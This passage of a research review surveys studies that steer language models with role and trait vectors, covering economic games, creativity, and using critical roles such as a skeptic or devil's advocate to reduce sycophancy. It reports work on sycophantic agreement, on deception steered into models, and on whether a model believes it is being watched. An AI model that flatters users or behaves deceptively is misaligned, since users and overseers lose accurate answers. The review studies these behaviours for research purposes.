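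GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reference answers by playing each role from a prompt, and it also judged the results. A model steered to play a nurse can therefore score well by matching GPT-4.1 mini's portrayal of a nurse, even if that portrayal is a stereotype. This makes the method better at detecting a missing role than a misportrayed one.

### Whether the Assistant Axis was a fair control

The comparison shows that a role vector does more than move the model away from its default. But the Assistant Axis is a weak baseline because it is a single direction for all 275 roles, so it can't make a nurse sound different from a judge. A vector that carried only a role's subject matter would probably also outperform both the Assistant Axis and a random direction.

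The averages may also exaggerate the gap. The control's score of 41.1 is an average over all the strengths tested, including those at which its vocabulary had already narrowed. Comparing each direction at its best strength would be fairer. A 22-point lead over the axis also doesn't show that steering works better than a role prompt, which is much easier to use.

Another role's vector would be a more demanding control. If a nurse vector raises the nurse score no more than a doctor vector does, the nurse vector hasn't captured what is specific to nurses. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ran a similar check by scoring each steered answer against the other roles' criteria.

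Random vectors are also useful, but one is not enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on an OLMo model, a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The researchers' vector had a much larger effect, but a shift as large as the random direction's could hide or exaggerate the effect of a weaker vector.

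### Choosing a strength for each role

Most roles improved as Song and colleagues steered more strongly, but 38 of them, or about 14%, got worse on all six measures. Song and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a strength for each role instead of using one high setting for everybody. An invented example with two roles shows how much this can matter:

| Strength | Role A | Role B | Average |
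|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 66 | 58 |
| 2 | 60 | 61 | 60.5 |
| 3 | 68 | 52 | 60 |
| 4 | 74 | 40 | 57 |

The best single strength gives an average of 60.5. Using strength 4 for role A and strength 1 for role B gives 70.

The score may decline because even the lowest strength tested was too high, in which case weaker steering would help. The unsteered model may already have been close to the role, leaving the vector little to add. Or the vector may represent something other than the role, in which case no strength will work. Comparing the scores with those of the unsteered model and those at a few lower strengths would help distinguish these causes.

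Roles differ in how they respond to steering, as the lawyer and the sock did in *Cool as a Cucumber*. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* argues that the usual search for a steering strength may miss the best setting because it covers a limited range in units with no clear meaning. The paper instead measures strength in psychologically meaningful units and increases it for as long as the text stays fluent.

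Choosing the best of four scores also favours scores that are high by chance, as it did with the exam questions. A researcher with 228 questions could choose each role's steering strength using half of them and test it on the other half.

### A direction from individuals to institutions

Some roles differ mainly in social scale, such as a worried parent thinking about one family and a central bank governor thinking about an economy. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in the activations of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 75 roles, 15 at each of five levels of scale. Each model answered 240 questions in every role under five differently worded prompts, for a total of 90,000 answers per model.

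They then averaged the activations for each role and subtracted the mean of the two lowest levels from the mean of the two highest. The result is the Granularity Axis. The average positions of the roles along it were:

| Level | Example | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Worried parent | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Group or community | Community organiser | 11.1 | 1.2 |
| Organisation | Hospital administrator | 17.3 | 2.1 |
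| Institution | Central bank governor | 22.6 | 3.2 |
| Nation or larger | World Bank president | 23.3 | 3.3 |

The researchers left organisations out of the subtraction, but organisations still fell in the middle, which is good evidence that the direction tracks a scale rather than just separating two groups. The roles also kept nearly the same order when the researchers gave the models the same answer text for every role, so the order doesn't depend on differences in what each role wrote. Five people who saw only the role descriptions agreed with the researchers' levels for 88% of roles.

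The axis nearly coincides with the first principal component of these roles, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 in Qwen and 0.96 in Llama. Lu and colleagues found that the first component of their roles ran from the assistant to fantastical characters. Both results can be right, because PCA finds the largest differences within the set of roles it is given, and Qin and colleagues chose theirs to differ in scale. The two axes are fairly distinct, with a similarity of 0.23 in Qwen and 0.35 in Llama.

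Qin and colleagues acknowledge that roles with a wider scope also tend to have more authority, a more abstract and institutional vocabulary, and a longer time horizon. Adding the axis could therefore make an answer sound official without making the model reason about a whole society.

### How the two models responded

To test the effect on answers, the researchers steered at layer 18 with strengths of −4 and 4. They used 40 general questions about social policy and 12 that leave room for a local answer. GPT-5.4 mini rated each answer from 1 (individual) to 5 (national or global):

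| Model and questions | Steered to individual | No steering | Steered to institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, general | 4.82 | 4.90 | 4.98 |
| Qwen, local | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| Llama, general | 3.13 | 4.53 | 4.90 |
| Llama, local | 1.58 | 2.00 | 3.17 |

Llama's score on the local questions changed most clearly, rising from 2.00 to 3.17. Nine of the 12 answers rose by one or two points, and three did not change. A second judge, from Google, gave lower scores but a similar rise, from 1.42 to 2.50. Steering along random directions or the Assistant Axis did not reproduce these shifts. But 12 questions is very few, and Qin and colleagues wrote them for this purpose, with help from a language model, after the general questions had left Qwen's scores almost no room to rise.

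On general questions, such as how to handle rising housing costs, both models answer by default like a policy institute. A simulated tenant should instead suggest things like talking to the landlord or finding a flatmate, and neither model could be steered well towards such answers. Steering barely changed Qwen's answers. It changed Llama's much more, but 42.5% of them degenerated into repetitive or nonsensical text, and the 23 usable answers still averaged 3.00, the level of an organisation rather than a person.

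Qin and colleagues describe Qwen as stable but conservative and Llama as responsive but fragile. Part of that contrast may come from the units of steering strength. In the table of positions, the top two levels average 17.1 higher than the bottom two in Qwen, but only 3.1 higher in Llama. If the researchers scaled the vector to length 1, a strength of 4 covers about a quarter of that distance in Qwen and more than the whole distance in Llama.

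The paper's formula leaves the vector unscaled, so a strength of 4 would equal four times the distance from individuals to institutions in both models. But Qwen still wrote mostly sensible text at a strength of 36, which is hard to believe if each unit covered that full distance. In a small check on five local questions, a strength of 12 moved Qwen from 2.6 to 4.0 without any degenerate text, so Qwen may have needed stronger steering. A strength chosen on one model is therefore a poor guide to another, even when both have about 8 billion parameters.

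### Whether steering changes decisions

An agent in a simulated economy has to spend, save or share, and a judge that rates its prose may miss choices that don't fit its role. Economists' games are a convenient test because each choice is a number or one of two options. Experiments so far have mostly steered traits, such as altruism, rather than roles.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5 7B. They had the model respond to 50 moral dilemmas under instructions that encouraged either generosity or self-interest, then took the difference between the average activations at layer 20 under the two kinds of instructions. They used this vector to steer the model in six games. In the dictator game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether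 to cooperate with or betray the other.

Steering changed the model's decisions and the reasons it gave for them. In the dictator game, the model gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at a strength of 3. It also cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma. In its reasons, it used the word "utility" 1.5 times per answer at a strength of −3 and almost never at 3.

Steering away from altruism was unreliable. The model became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but beyond that it offered more money again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism in the activations. A simulation that needs both selfish and altruistic people may therefore need a separate vector for selfishness.

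The model's words and choices also sometimes failed to match. In a game where the player had hurt the other person and could pay compensation, strong steering tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only half. The mismatch was more striking with a forgiveness vector in a trust game, where the player decides how much to invest with a partner who has previously kept everything. The steered model talked about rebuilding confidence, which the judge rated as highly forgiving, but sent less money than it did without steering.

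Sending a small amount first can be a sensible way to restore trust, but a researcher who screened agents only by their text would have classed this one as unusually forgiving. Song and colleagues' profile ratings could miss the same kind of mismatch between what an agent says and what it does.

### Whether the effect carries over to other games

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of persuasive wording by measuring the choice directly. They averaged the possible amounts, weighting each by the probability Llama 3.1 8B assigned to it as the next token. They built their vector from sparse-autoencoder features that differed between two prompts, which were identical except that one described a "generous" decision maker and the other a "selfish" one.

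They built the vector on the dictator game and then applied it to other games. In a trust game, the average investment rose from 16.4% of the player's money to 43.2% with positive steering and fell to 2.8% with negative steering. The vector hardly changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just pushing numbers up or down. *MetaSteer* (2026) also tests whether a fixed intervention carries over from writing to decisions, and reports that the intervention outperformed an existing method for agents in five of six game and social settings.

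Without steering, Qwen gave away 15% in Sun and Zhang's dictator game, while Llama gave 46.4% in Zhang and colleagues' version. People give about 28% on average, according to a review that Zhang and colleagues cite. To resemble an average person, Qwen would need a little steering towards generosity, and Llama would need steering away from it. Simulating real people would require setting the steering strength to match human behaviour, which neither experiment did.

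### Steering a persona's gender

Ma's experiment is closer to steering an assigned role, because it steers an attribute of the character the model plays. Llama 3.1 8B played men and women aged 20 to 60 in a dictator game with $20. Without steering, the model correctly worked out what each player ended up with in 571 of 1,000 trials. In those trials it gave either nothing or half.

To build the gender vector, Ma subtracted the average activations for male characters from those for female ones while varying age and the rules of the game at random. Ma then removed the parts that overlapped with those variables and kept only the part along the direction separating trials where the character gave half from trials where the character gave nothing. Adding the resulting vector should strengthen the effect of being female on generosity, and subtracting it should weaken or reverse that effect.

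Ma tried 61 strengths at each of 31 layers, or 1,891 settings. In 320 of them, gender had a statistically significant effect on giving. But female characters gave more often in 315 of those settings, whether Ma added the vector or subtracted it. The correlation between strength and effect was below 0.05.

Ma interprets the significant results as evidence that steering can change the decision, and suggests that complex interactions hide the pattern. A simpler explanation is that steering did almost nothing. Without steering, the estimated effect of being female was 0.211, with a 95% interval from −0.153 to 0.575. If that estimate is about right, repeating the unsteered experiment would give a significant positive result about 20% of the time and a significant negative one almost never. Across Ma's steering settings, the rates were 16.7% and 0.3%. In that case, choosing the setting with the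 desired effect, as Ma suggests, would mean choosing a run that produced it by chance.

### Prompts, features and probes compared

Fan and colleagues used 40 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B to test whether steering gives researchers more control than prompting. They targeted two preferences (risk-taking and altruism) and creative ability, none of which is a role.

For risk, each agent chose between a certain 50 tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of winning a larger prize. At a prize of 100 the two options are worth the same on average, so an agent that demands more than 100 is cautious. Fan and colleagues raised the prize step by step to find where the agents switched to the gamble:

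| Method | Prize at which agents switched |
|---|---|
| No intervention | About 125 |
| Prompt: "barely risky" | No change |
| Prompt: "slightly risky" | 20–25 |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 97–101 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | About 140 |
| Risk features, moderate increase | About 75 |
| Risk features, larger increase | 65–70 |
| Probe direction | Adjustable from about 30 to 200 |

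With prompting, a small change in wording turned no effect into an extreme one. Changing how many of the worked examples had the gamble as the answer made almost no difference. Increasing two risk-related sparse-autoencoder features had a more gradual effect. Steering along the probe direction gave the finest control, because the researchers could search for the strength that produced a chosen switching point. They missed that point by only about 2 tokens on average. A researcher could use this method to build a population with a realistic spread of attitudes to risk, which would help counter flattening.

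Prompts did better on the other tasks. When agents decided whether to accept a share of 100 tokens, changing the worked examples in the prompt moved the lowest acceptable offer from about 10 to 40. On a test of inventive uses for a brick, an instruction to reason first raised creativity by 1.52 points on a 10-point scale, while strengthening the model's creativity features lowered it by 0.23. Steering's advantage seems to depend on the trait, and Fan and colleagues say it narrows against stronger prompts.

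It is also doubtful that the probes learned the traits they are named after. To train the risk probe, the researchers ran the model on many prizes and labelled each trial by its choice. The model gambled when the prize was large, so the probe could have learned to recognise a large prize. Steering along the probe's direction would then have the same effect as raising the prize, without making the agent bolder in general. Testing the direction on a different risk, such as whether to lend money to a stranger, would help show whether the probe learned boldness or prize size.

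Another problem with the altruism probe is that Fan and colleagues count accepting an offer as altruistic. If the agent refuses, both players get nothing, so a completely selfish agent would accept any offer above zero. An agent steered to accept 10 tokens out of 100 could be generous, greedy or agreeable, and its behaviour in a simulated market would depend on which of these it was.

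## Role vectors reused to reduce flattery and vary ideas

Fan and colleagues' risk direction may work only on gambles like the ones they used to find it. A role vector would save researchers a lot of work if it also helped with tasks not used to build it. Researchers have tried this with sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and with creative tasks, for which they merged several roles in one model. They report large gains in both experiments, but it is doubtful how much of the improvement comes from the roles.

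### Critical roles against a trained vector

The standard way to steer against sycophancy is contrastive activation addition, which needs labelled examples of the behaviour. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), Kelkar and colleagues instead used role vectors that Lu and colleagues had published. Each vector is the difference between the model's activations in a role and in its default state. Three of the roles were critical (skeptic, devil's advocate and judge) and three were conformist (peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator).

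The researchers added each vector at one middle layer of Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. For comparison, they also tested ten random vectors and a vector they trained on about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

The test used 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user states a view, and the model chooses between answers A and B, one of which matches that view. The researchers asked each question twice, with the options swapped the second time, because Gemma chose A 93% of the time. They picked steering strengths using half the questions and tested on the other half. Philosophers disagree about most such questions, so the test measures agreement with a user's opinion more than agreement with a mistake.

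The main score is the log-odds of the flattering answer:

log-odds = log p(answer matching the user) − log p(other answer)

A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. Gemma's average without steering was 1.01, which makes the flattering answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other one. The skeptic vector lowered the average to 0.30, which makes the flattering answer about 1.3 times as likely. Unsteered Gemma preferred the flattering answer 59.7% of the time, and Qwen preferred it 84% of the time.

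| Vector | Gemma, log-odds | Gemma, flattering answers | Qwen, log-odds | Qwen, flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

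On average, the three critical roles had 68% of the trained vector's effect on log-odds in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. These are the paper's headline figures, but the ranking of the two models reverses if we measure the effect by the answers they chose, with about 103% in Gemma and only 62% in Qwen. Much of the difference comes from the judge vector, which lowered Qwen's log-odds nearly as much as the skeptic vector did but changed far fewer answers. If log-odds fall from 5 to 3, for example, the model is less sure of the flattering answer but still chooses it.

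The random vectors also make the Qwen result less convincing. Their effects on Qwen's log-odds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the effects of the skeptic and judge vectors were only slightly more than one standard deviation beyond the random average. Quite a few random directions would probably do as well on that measure. In Gemma the standard deviation was 0.15, and the effects of the critical roles were about 2.5 to 3.7 standard deviations beyond the average, so the roles clearly matter there. In Qwen, the best evidence is the number of answers that changed with the skeptic and devil's advocate vectors.

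### Accuracy when the user is right

A model that always disagreed with the user would score very well on this test. To check for this, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and eight false ones. They first scored the answers by searching for keywords. Qwen got 14 of 16 right with the judge vector, 13 with the skeptic vector, 12 without steering and only 9 with the trained vector. In an early version of the paper, they concluded that role vectors preserve accuracy when the user is correct and that the trained vector does not.

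The revised version withdraws that conclusion. The keyword search had counted a plain agreement that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. When the researchers had an AI model reread the saved answers, the trained vector, the skeptic vector, the judge vector and the unsteered model all scored 16 out of 16. The devil's advocate vector scored 13, with three answers unclear. The old claim still appears in places such as the abstract on the conference's listing and *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, September 2026).

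The corrected scores don't show that the vectors are harmless either, because the claims were too easy to reveal moderate damage. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) used a harder test on Llama 3 8B, in which the user asserts one side of a question in some trials and the opposite side in others. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is deferring to the user. If it agrees that the Earth is round but not that it is flat, its position doesn't depend on what the user asserts.

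Buchan steered a model with the difference between its average activations before disagreeing and before agreeing. This reduced the model's agreement by 89% on topics where it had deferred to both sides, but also reduced its agreement with true statements by 20%. Nobody has run this test on role vectors. A skeptic vector could plausibly also reduce agreement with true statements, since a skeptic doubts those too.

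Aamir and Bin Adil tested sycophancy in the strict sense by asking two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trivia questions and then challenging their answers. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases. Asking "Are you sure?" changed Qwen's answers more often than an emotional appeal did, and the reverse was true for Llama. Because the effects of different kinds of pressure vary so much, a vector that works on philosophical opinions may not help a model keep a correct answer.

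### Why conformist roles did not increase flattery

Vectors for three conformist roles, such as peacekeeper, barely made Gemma more sycophantic, raising the log-odds of the flattering answer by only 0.03 on average. A larger increase might be expected if a skeptic vector makes a model less sycophantic. Qwen was a poor test of this because it already gave the flattering answer 84% of the time and the pacifist vector made its text repeat in loops.

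In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah and Mishra (2026) used prompts to assign 275 personas to 13 models. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas were significantly more sycophantic. Assigning an agreeable role by prompt can therefore increase sycophancy, although the vectors for such roles did not.

One likely reason is that the default assistant is already about as agreeable as a peacekeeper. Lu and colleagues found that collaborator and facilitator were among the five roles closest to Qwen's default. Suppose the first number in an activation measures how far the model is from its default, and the second measures how critical it is. The default is (0, 0), a judge is (2, 2) and a peacekeeper is (2, 0). Adding the judge vector makes the model more critical, but adding or subtracting the peacekeeper vector gives (2, 0) or (−2, 0), which leaves the second number unchanged.

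In Gemma, the real judge and peacekeeper vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.65, close to the 0.71 in this example, and the judge vector is closer to peacekeeper than to skeptic or devil's advocate. Subtracting a conformist role is therefore a poor substitute for adding a critical one. In Qwen, subtracting the peacekeeper vector lowered the log-odds by 0.71, less than the average for random vectors at the same strength, and hardly changed the share of flattering answers.

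*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same limit for personality traits. Subtracting one trait's vector helps the model express another when the two are opposed, but has little effect when they are closely aligned.

### Whether the role's name predicts its effect

The names of the critical roles were also less reliable for predicting the effect of steering than the main results suggest. The researchers tested two more critical roles, scientist and contrarian, but left both out of the averages. Steering Gemma towards these roles reduced sycophancy. For Qwen, the researchers selected negative strengths, so steering away from the roles reduced it. Steering Qwen away from the contrarian lowered its log-odds by 2.27, as much as steering it towards the devil's advocate did, although the two names mean nearly the same thing.

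Scepticism, or something close to it, probably accounts for the drop in sycophancy in Gemma. The results count against another possible explanation, that any role reduces sycophancy by taking the model out of its default state. The peacekeeper and pacifist vectors also point away from the default, and the researchers added them at the same strength as the critical vectors, but they had almost no effect.

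The Qwen results don't support either explanation well. The researchers also steered with the Assistant Axis, where a positive strength pushes the model further into its default role under Lu and colleagues' sign convention. Positive steering lowered Qwen's log-odds by 2.41, more than any critical role or the trained vector did. Leaving the default role can't be necessary if moving towards it works so well. Qwen starts with a strong preference for the flattering answer, so perhaps many large disturbances weaken that preference, whatever they represent.

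A better test of skepticism would remove the part that all role vectors share, then steer with what is left of the skeptic vector. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues separated their occupational vectors this way. Kelkar and colleagues chose not to, because they wanted to move the model away from its default.

The cosine similarities between the role vectors and the trained vector were all below 0.17 in absolute value. In Gemma, the skeptic and judge vectors even pointed very slightly towards sycophancy. So the role vectors don't simply reproduce the trained direction, although two different directions can still affect the same later computation.

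Flattering language and agreement can also change separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found distinct directions for praising users and for agreeing with them, and showed that one can be changed without affecting the other. When a user wrote as the philosopher John Locke, unsteered Gemma called it an honour to converse with him. With the skeptic vector, it respectfully disagreed and raised the problem of induction. But it chose the same answer, A or B, in both cases, so a developer who read only the prose would have overestimated the change.

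### Merging several roles in one model

Teams of agents with different roles can produce more varied ideas than a single model, but their discussions are slow and expensive. Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BILLY*, tried to get the same benefit by adding several role vectors to one model at once. They built each vector with the persona-vector recipe, comparing answers under a role prompt with answers under a neutral one, and then took the average:

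v = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The standard mixture was the average of four role vectors: a creative professional, an environmentalist and two copies of a futurist, to match a discussion group with two futurists. The researchers added this average at layer 20 with a strength of 2, which amounts to adding half of the creative vector, half of the environmentalist vector and one whole futurist vector. Averaging divides each vector by the total number of vectors, so adding another role weakens the others.

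The creativity tests came from a set first designed for children. One asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a mug, another for examples of a category such as square things, and a third for similarities between two objects. The fourth concerns scientific uses and problems. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 for originality and for elaboration (level of detail).

Pai and colleagues compared the merged vector with a single model, a prompt that assigned all three roles at once, and LLM Discussion, an existing system in which agents exchange ideas for five rounds. The originality scores below are averages over the four tests, and the times and costs are for Llama 3.1 8B:

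| Method | Originality, Qwen2.5-7B | Originality, Llama 3.1 8B | Seconds per question | Cost of 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 3.38 | 3.27 | 23.9 | $0.25 |
| Prompt with three roles | 3.57 | 3.43 | 36.8 | $0.56 |
| Discussion group | 3.54 | 3.46 | 513 | $25.50 |
| Merged vector | 4.53 | 4.45 | 19 | $0.30 |

The merged vector scored about a point higher for originality than the group, took about 4% as long and cost about 1% as much. The group's answers were more detailed on all four tests with Qwen, while the merged vector's were more detailed on three of the four with Llama. A third model, Gemma 3 4B, already scored 4.89 for originality on its own, so it had almost no room to improve.

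The savings are real, but this group was easy to beat. All of its agents ran on the same small model, and in one published discussion the environmentalist agent's second answer was almost identical to its first, even though it had received the other agents' ideas. The result doesn't show that a merged vector can replace a group of stronger or more varied models.

### What the creativity scores reward

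Human raters saw a smaller advantage in originality. Eleven volunteers rated a few answers from each method, and the merged vector beat the group by 0.96 points on the similarities test but by only 0.12 to 0.30 on the other three. With about eleven ratings per average, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The merged vector's lead in detail was much larger, from 0.92 to 1.84 points.

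Part of the originality score may come from strange language. When Pai and colleagues asked for a redesigned hospital, the model, steered with the creative and environmentalist vectors, proposed that "gravity-defying gravitational waves cradle fragile forms". No hospital could use this idea, but the scoring did not include usefulness or coherence. Raising the temperature improved originality only slightly, so random variety alone can't explain the gain. The researchers did not test random vectors, which would show whether any strong steering produces this kind of writing.

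They also left out two standard measures of creativity, the number of ideas and the number of different kinds of idea, arguing that language models can produce as many as anyone asks for. But counting the kinds of idea is the obvious way to check whether one model has replaced a varied group, since five original uses for a mug could all come from the same point of view.

### Whether the merged roles remain recognisable

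To see which roles came through in Llama's answers, Pai and colleagues had three LLM judges divide 100 points among five traits. The three most relevant traits scored as follows:

| Steering | Analytical | Creative | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 18.9 | 14.9 |
| Creative professional | 13.2 | 43.2 | 13.5 |
| Environmentalist | 23.1 | 19.2 | 30.8 |
| Both merged | 13.8 | 43.9 | 12.3 |

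Each vector worked on its own, but merging them pushed the environmentalist's share below its level in the unsteered model and produced a profile almost the same as the creative professional's. Every mixture that included the creative professional scored very highly for originality. Going from one vector to three raised the score noticeably, but going from four to seven brought no significant gain.

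Pai and colleagues suggest that the merged vector's answers took their content from the environmentalist role and their style from the creative professional role. In the hospital task, the model proposed community gardens with the environmentalist vector alone and "Fractal Forests" under glass domes with the merged vector. The scoring method could hide the environmentalist role's contribution, because it divides a fixed 100 points among the traits. Even so, a reader would have trouble recognizing that role in the merged answer.

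The researchers also measured how the merged vector changed the activations and found a positive component along both role vectors. This is weak evidence that the merger kept both roles, because adding the average of two vectors nearly always produces that result at the steered layer. The merger also applied the environmentalist vector at only half the strength used when steering with it alone, which may have been too weak to affect the model's words. Steering with the environmentalist vector alone at half strength would test this.

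Merging does not always erase a role. *PERSONA* (2026) added together nearly perpendicular vectors for inventiveness and nervousness, and the traits scored 87.9 and 44.8, compared with 88.4 and 45.6 when steered separately. Each vector kept its full strength because the two were summed, not averaged. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) warns that vectors often interfere with each other when simply summed, and proposes adapting each vector to the ones already applied.

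The largest test of pairs suggests that merging two roles often loses one of them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) merged 19 traits in every possible pair. Of the 171 pairs, 64 combined well, one trait dominated in 67, and the traits damaged each other in 40. In all 40, the model showed neither trait naturally, but steering could induce each one. If roles behave like traits, a developer can't assume that a role has survived merging without checking the output for it.

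A developer who wants distinct points of view could instead run the model once with each role vector and keep all the answers. At the prices above, four steered answers to each of 10,000 questions would cost about $1.20, less than a twentieth of the cost of the discussion group. Pai and colleagues did not test this.

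## How steering holds up across many behaviours, models and turns

Most experiments on role steering cover a few roles on one or two models, so a failure could come from the role, the model or the researchers' settings. Bas and Novak (2025) applied one procedure to 50 behaviours in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (another version is titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*). Steering did about as well as prompting for personality traits, but much worse for characters, occupations and famous people.

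### Fifty behaviours on one model

Bas and Novak worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. They built their vectors much like persona vectors, with five prompts that encouraged each behaviour and five that encouraged the opposite or neutral behaviour. They steered at layer 15 and tested each behaviour on 1,000 prompts, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, coherence and relevance. They compared steering with a plain role prompt that began "You are" and described the behaviour.

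| Group | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | Pirate, athlete, artist | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth group, style and format, gave mixed results. Steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than prompting at making the model write in capitals. Steering fell furthest behind prompting on specific identities. For example, it scored roughly 40 to 60 points lower on Marie Curie and the doctor.

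Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge that an identity requires. Llama has that knowledge, since a prompt is enough to bring it out. A vector averaged over many answers may keep Curie's manner but lose facts that appeared in only a few of them. Layer 15 may also have been a poor choice for these behaviours. Bas and Novak steered only at that layer, and they acknowledge that the best layer may differ between behaviours.

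Steering also damaged the answers. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. This makes some of the successes doubtful. Steering raised the hallucination score more than 60 points above prompting, but a badly disrupted model also makes things up, and a judge would probably count that as hallucination. Bas and Novak describe no control that steers in a random direction, which could show whether the increase came from the chosen direction or from general disruption.

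The paper also gives two conflicting rankings of the groups. In the test of steering strengths, character types and style cues reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower and declined sooner. But in the main comparison, personality traits scored far higher than character types. It is unclear which model the prompts ran on, because it is listed as Llama 3.1 8B in the text and Llama 2 70B in one chart's caption. Bas and Novak list fine-tuning as a third method but report no results for it.

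Prompting's lead over steering for occupations is still believable, because Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found the same lead on the same Llama model. They did not try contrasting a role with its opposite, but Bas and Novak used an opposite or neutral contrast, and prompting still outperformed steering by over 20 points for character types.

### Why a prompt can do better than a vector

Prompting also beats steering on tasks that don't involve roles. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on which prompts are better than steering at getting a model to include a given concept in its answer.

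One reason may be that a prompt affects some words much more than others. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured how much a prompt changes the activations at each token and found distinct patterns in where the change was large. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it pushes equally hard on "the" and on a word that expresses the persona. The paper's method trains a small probe to estimate from the activations how strongly the prompt would have changed them, then scales the vector to match. Its tests include personas. Yang and colleagues also used a probe to set steering strength, but theirs estimated the risk that their software agents would overstep.

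Zhu and Zhu showed that, under certain conditions, steering one existing token has exactly the same effect on an attention head's output as adding one token to the prompt. Steering only the start of an answer might therefore weaken over long conversations, as prompts do, because later text would draw attention away from both. This is speculative, since their result covers only single attention heads.

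### Strength and the amount of data

In Bas and Novak's tests, vectors made from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those made from more examples kept improving as the strength rose, until quality collapsed. Bas and Novak suggest that about 10 examples are enough to find the direction and that 100 or more reduce the noise. The paper plots this result only for the vegan persona, so it may not apply equally to every role.

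Steering multiplies everything in the vector, including noise. If each example contributes independent noise of size 10, averaging 10 examples leaves noise of about 3.2, and averaging 100 leaves 1. At a strength of 5, steering then adds noise of about 16 to the activations with 10 examples, and 5 with 100.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in the vectors themselves. Repeated vectors for one behaviour varied widely when computed from 5 to 30 random examples, but had a cosine similarity above 0.99 when computed from 200 to 500. However, more data doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as when all the lawyer examples are about law.

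### Vectors that backfire on some inputs

An average score can hide that a vector works on some questions and has the opposite effect on others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this closely, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, most about a model's personality or beliefs, such as whether it believes humans are watching it.

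For each question, they measured the model's score for the target option minus its score for the other option, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The vector's steerability is the slope of this difference as strength increases. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength raises the difference by 2 points, and a negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the target option. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and half have a slope of −1, the average is still positive, at 1, even though steering has the opposite of the intended effect on half the questions.

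In several sets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training examples so that A and B were correct equally often, but some vectors still worked much better when the target answer was A, and others when it was B. Potertì and colleagues also used answer letters to choose their expert role vectors, so their scores could contain a similar bias.

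Tan and colleagues also built vectors under a plain prompt and used them under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the plain prompt were usually easy to steer under the others, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5 14B. But on average the vectors worked less well under the new prompts, especially in Qwen. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for roles, because developers usually want steering where a model would otherwise behave differently.

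### Whether geometry predicts success

Braun and colleagues found that researchers can tell from the activations which steering vectors will work, at least for two-option questions, which could help them avoid a lot of testing. They built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B and steered at layer 13. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

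Two properties of the training activations predicted larger effects and fewer reversals. One was how closely the activation differences from individual training pairs align with their average. Suppose one behaviour has two training pairs, with differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. A second behaviour's differences, (3, 9) and (3, −9), have the same average, but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it. Both behaviours therefore get the same steering vector, but it is a poor match for either of the second behaviour's differences.

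The other property is how cleanly the vector separates examples with the behaviour from those without it:

d′ = (distance between the two means) / (spread within each group)

If the means are 4 apart and the spread is 1, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. Increasing the spread to 8 lowers d′ to 0.5, and the groups mostly overlap.

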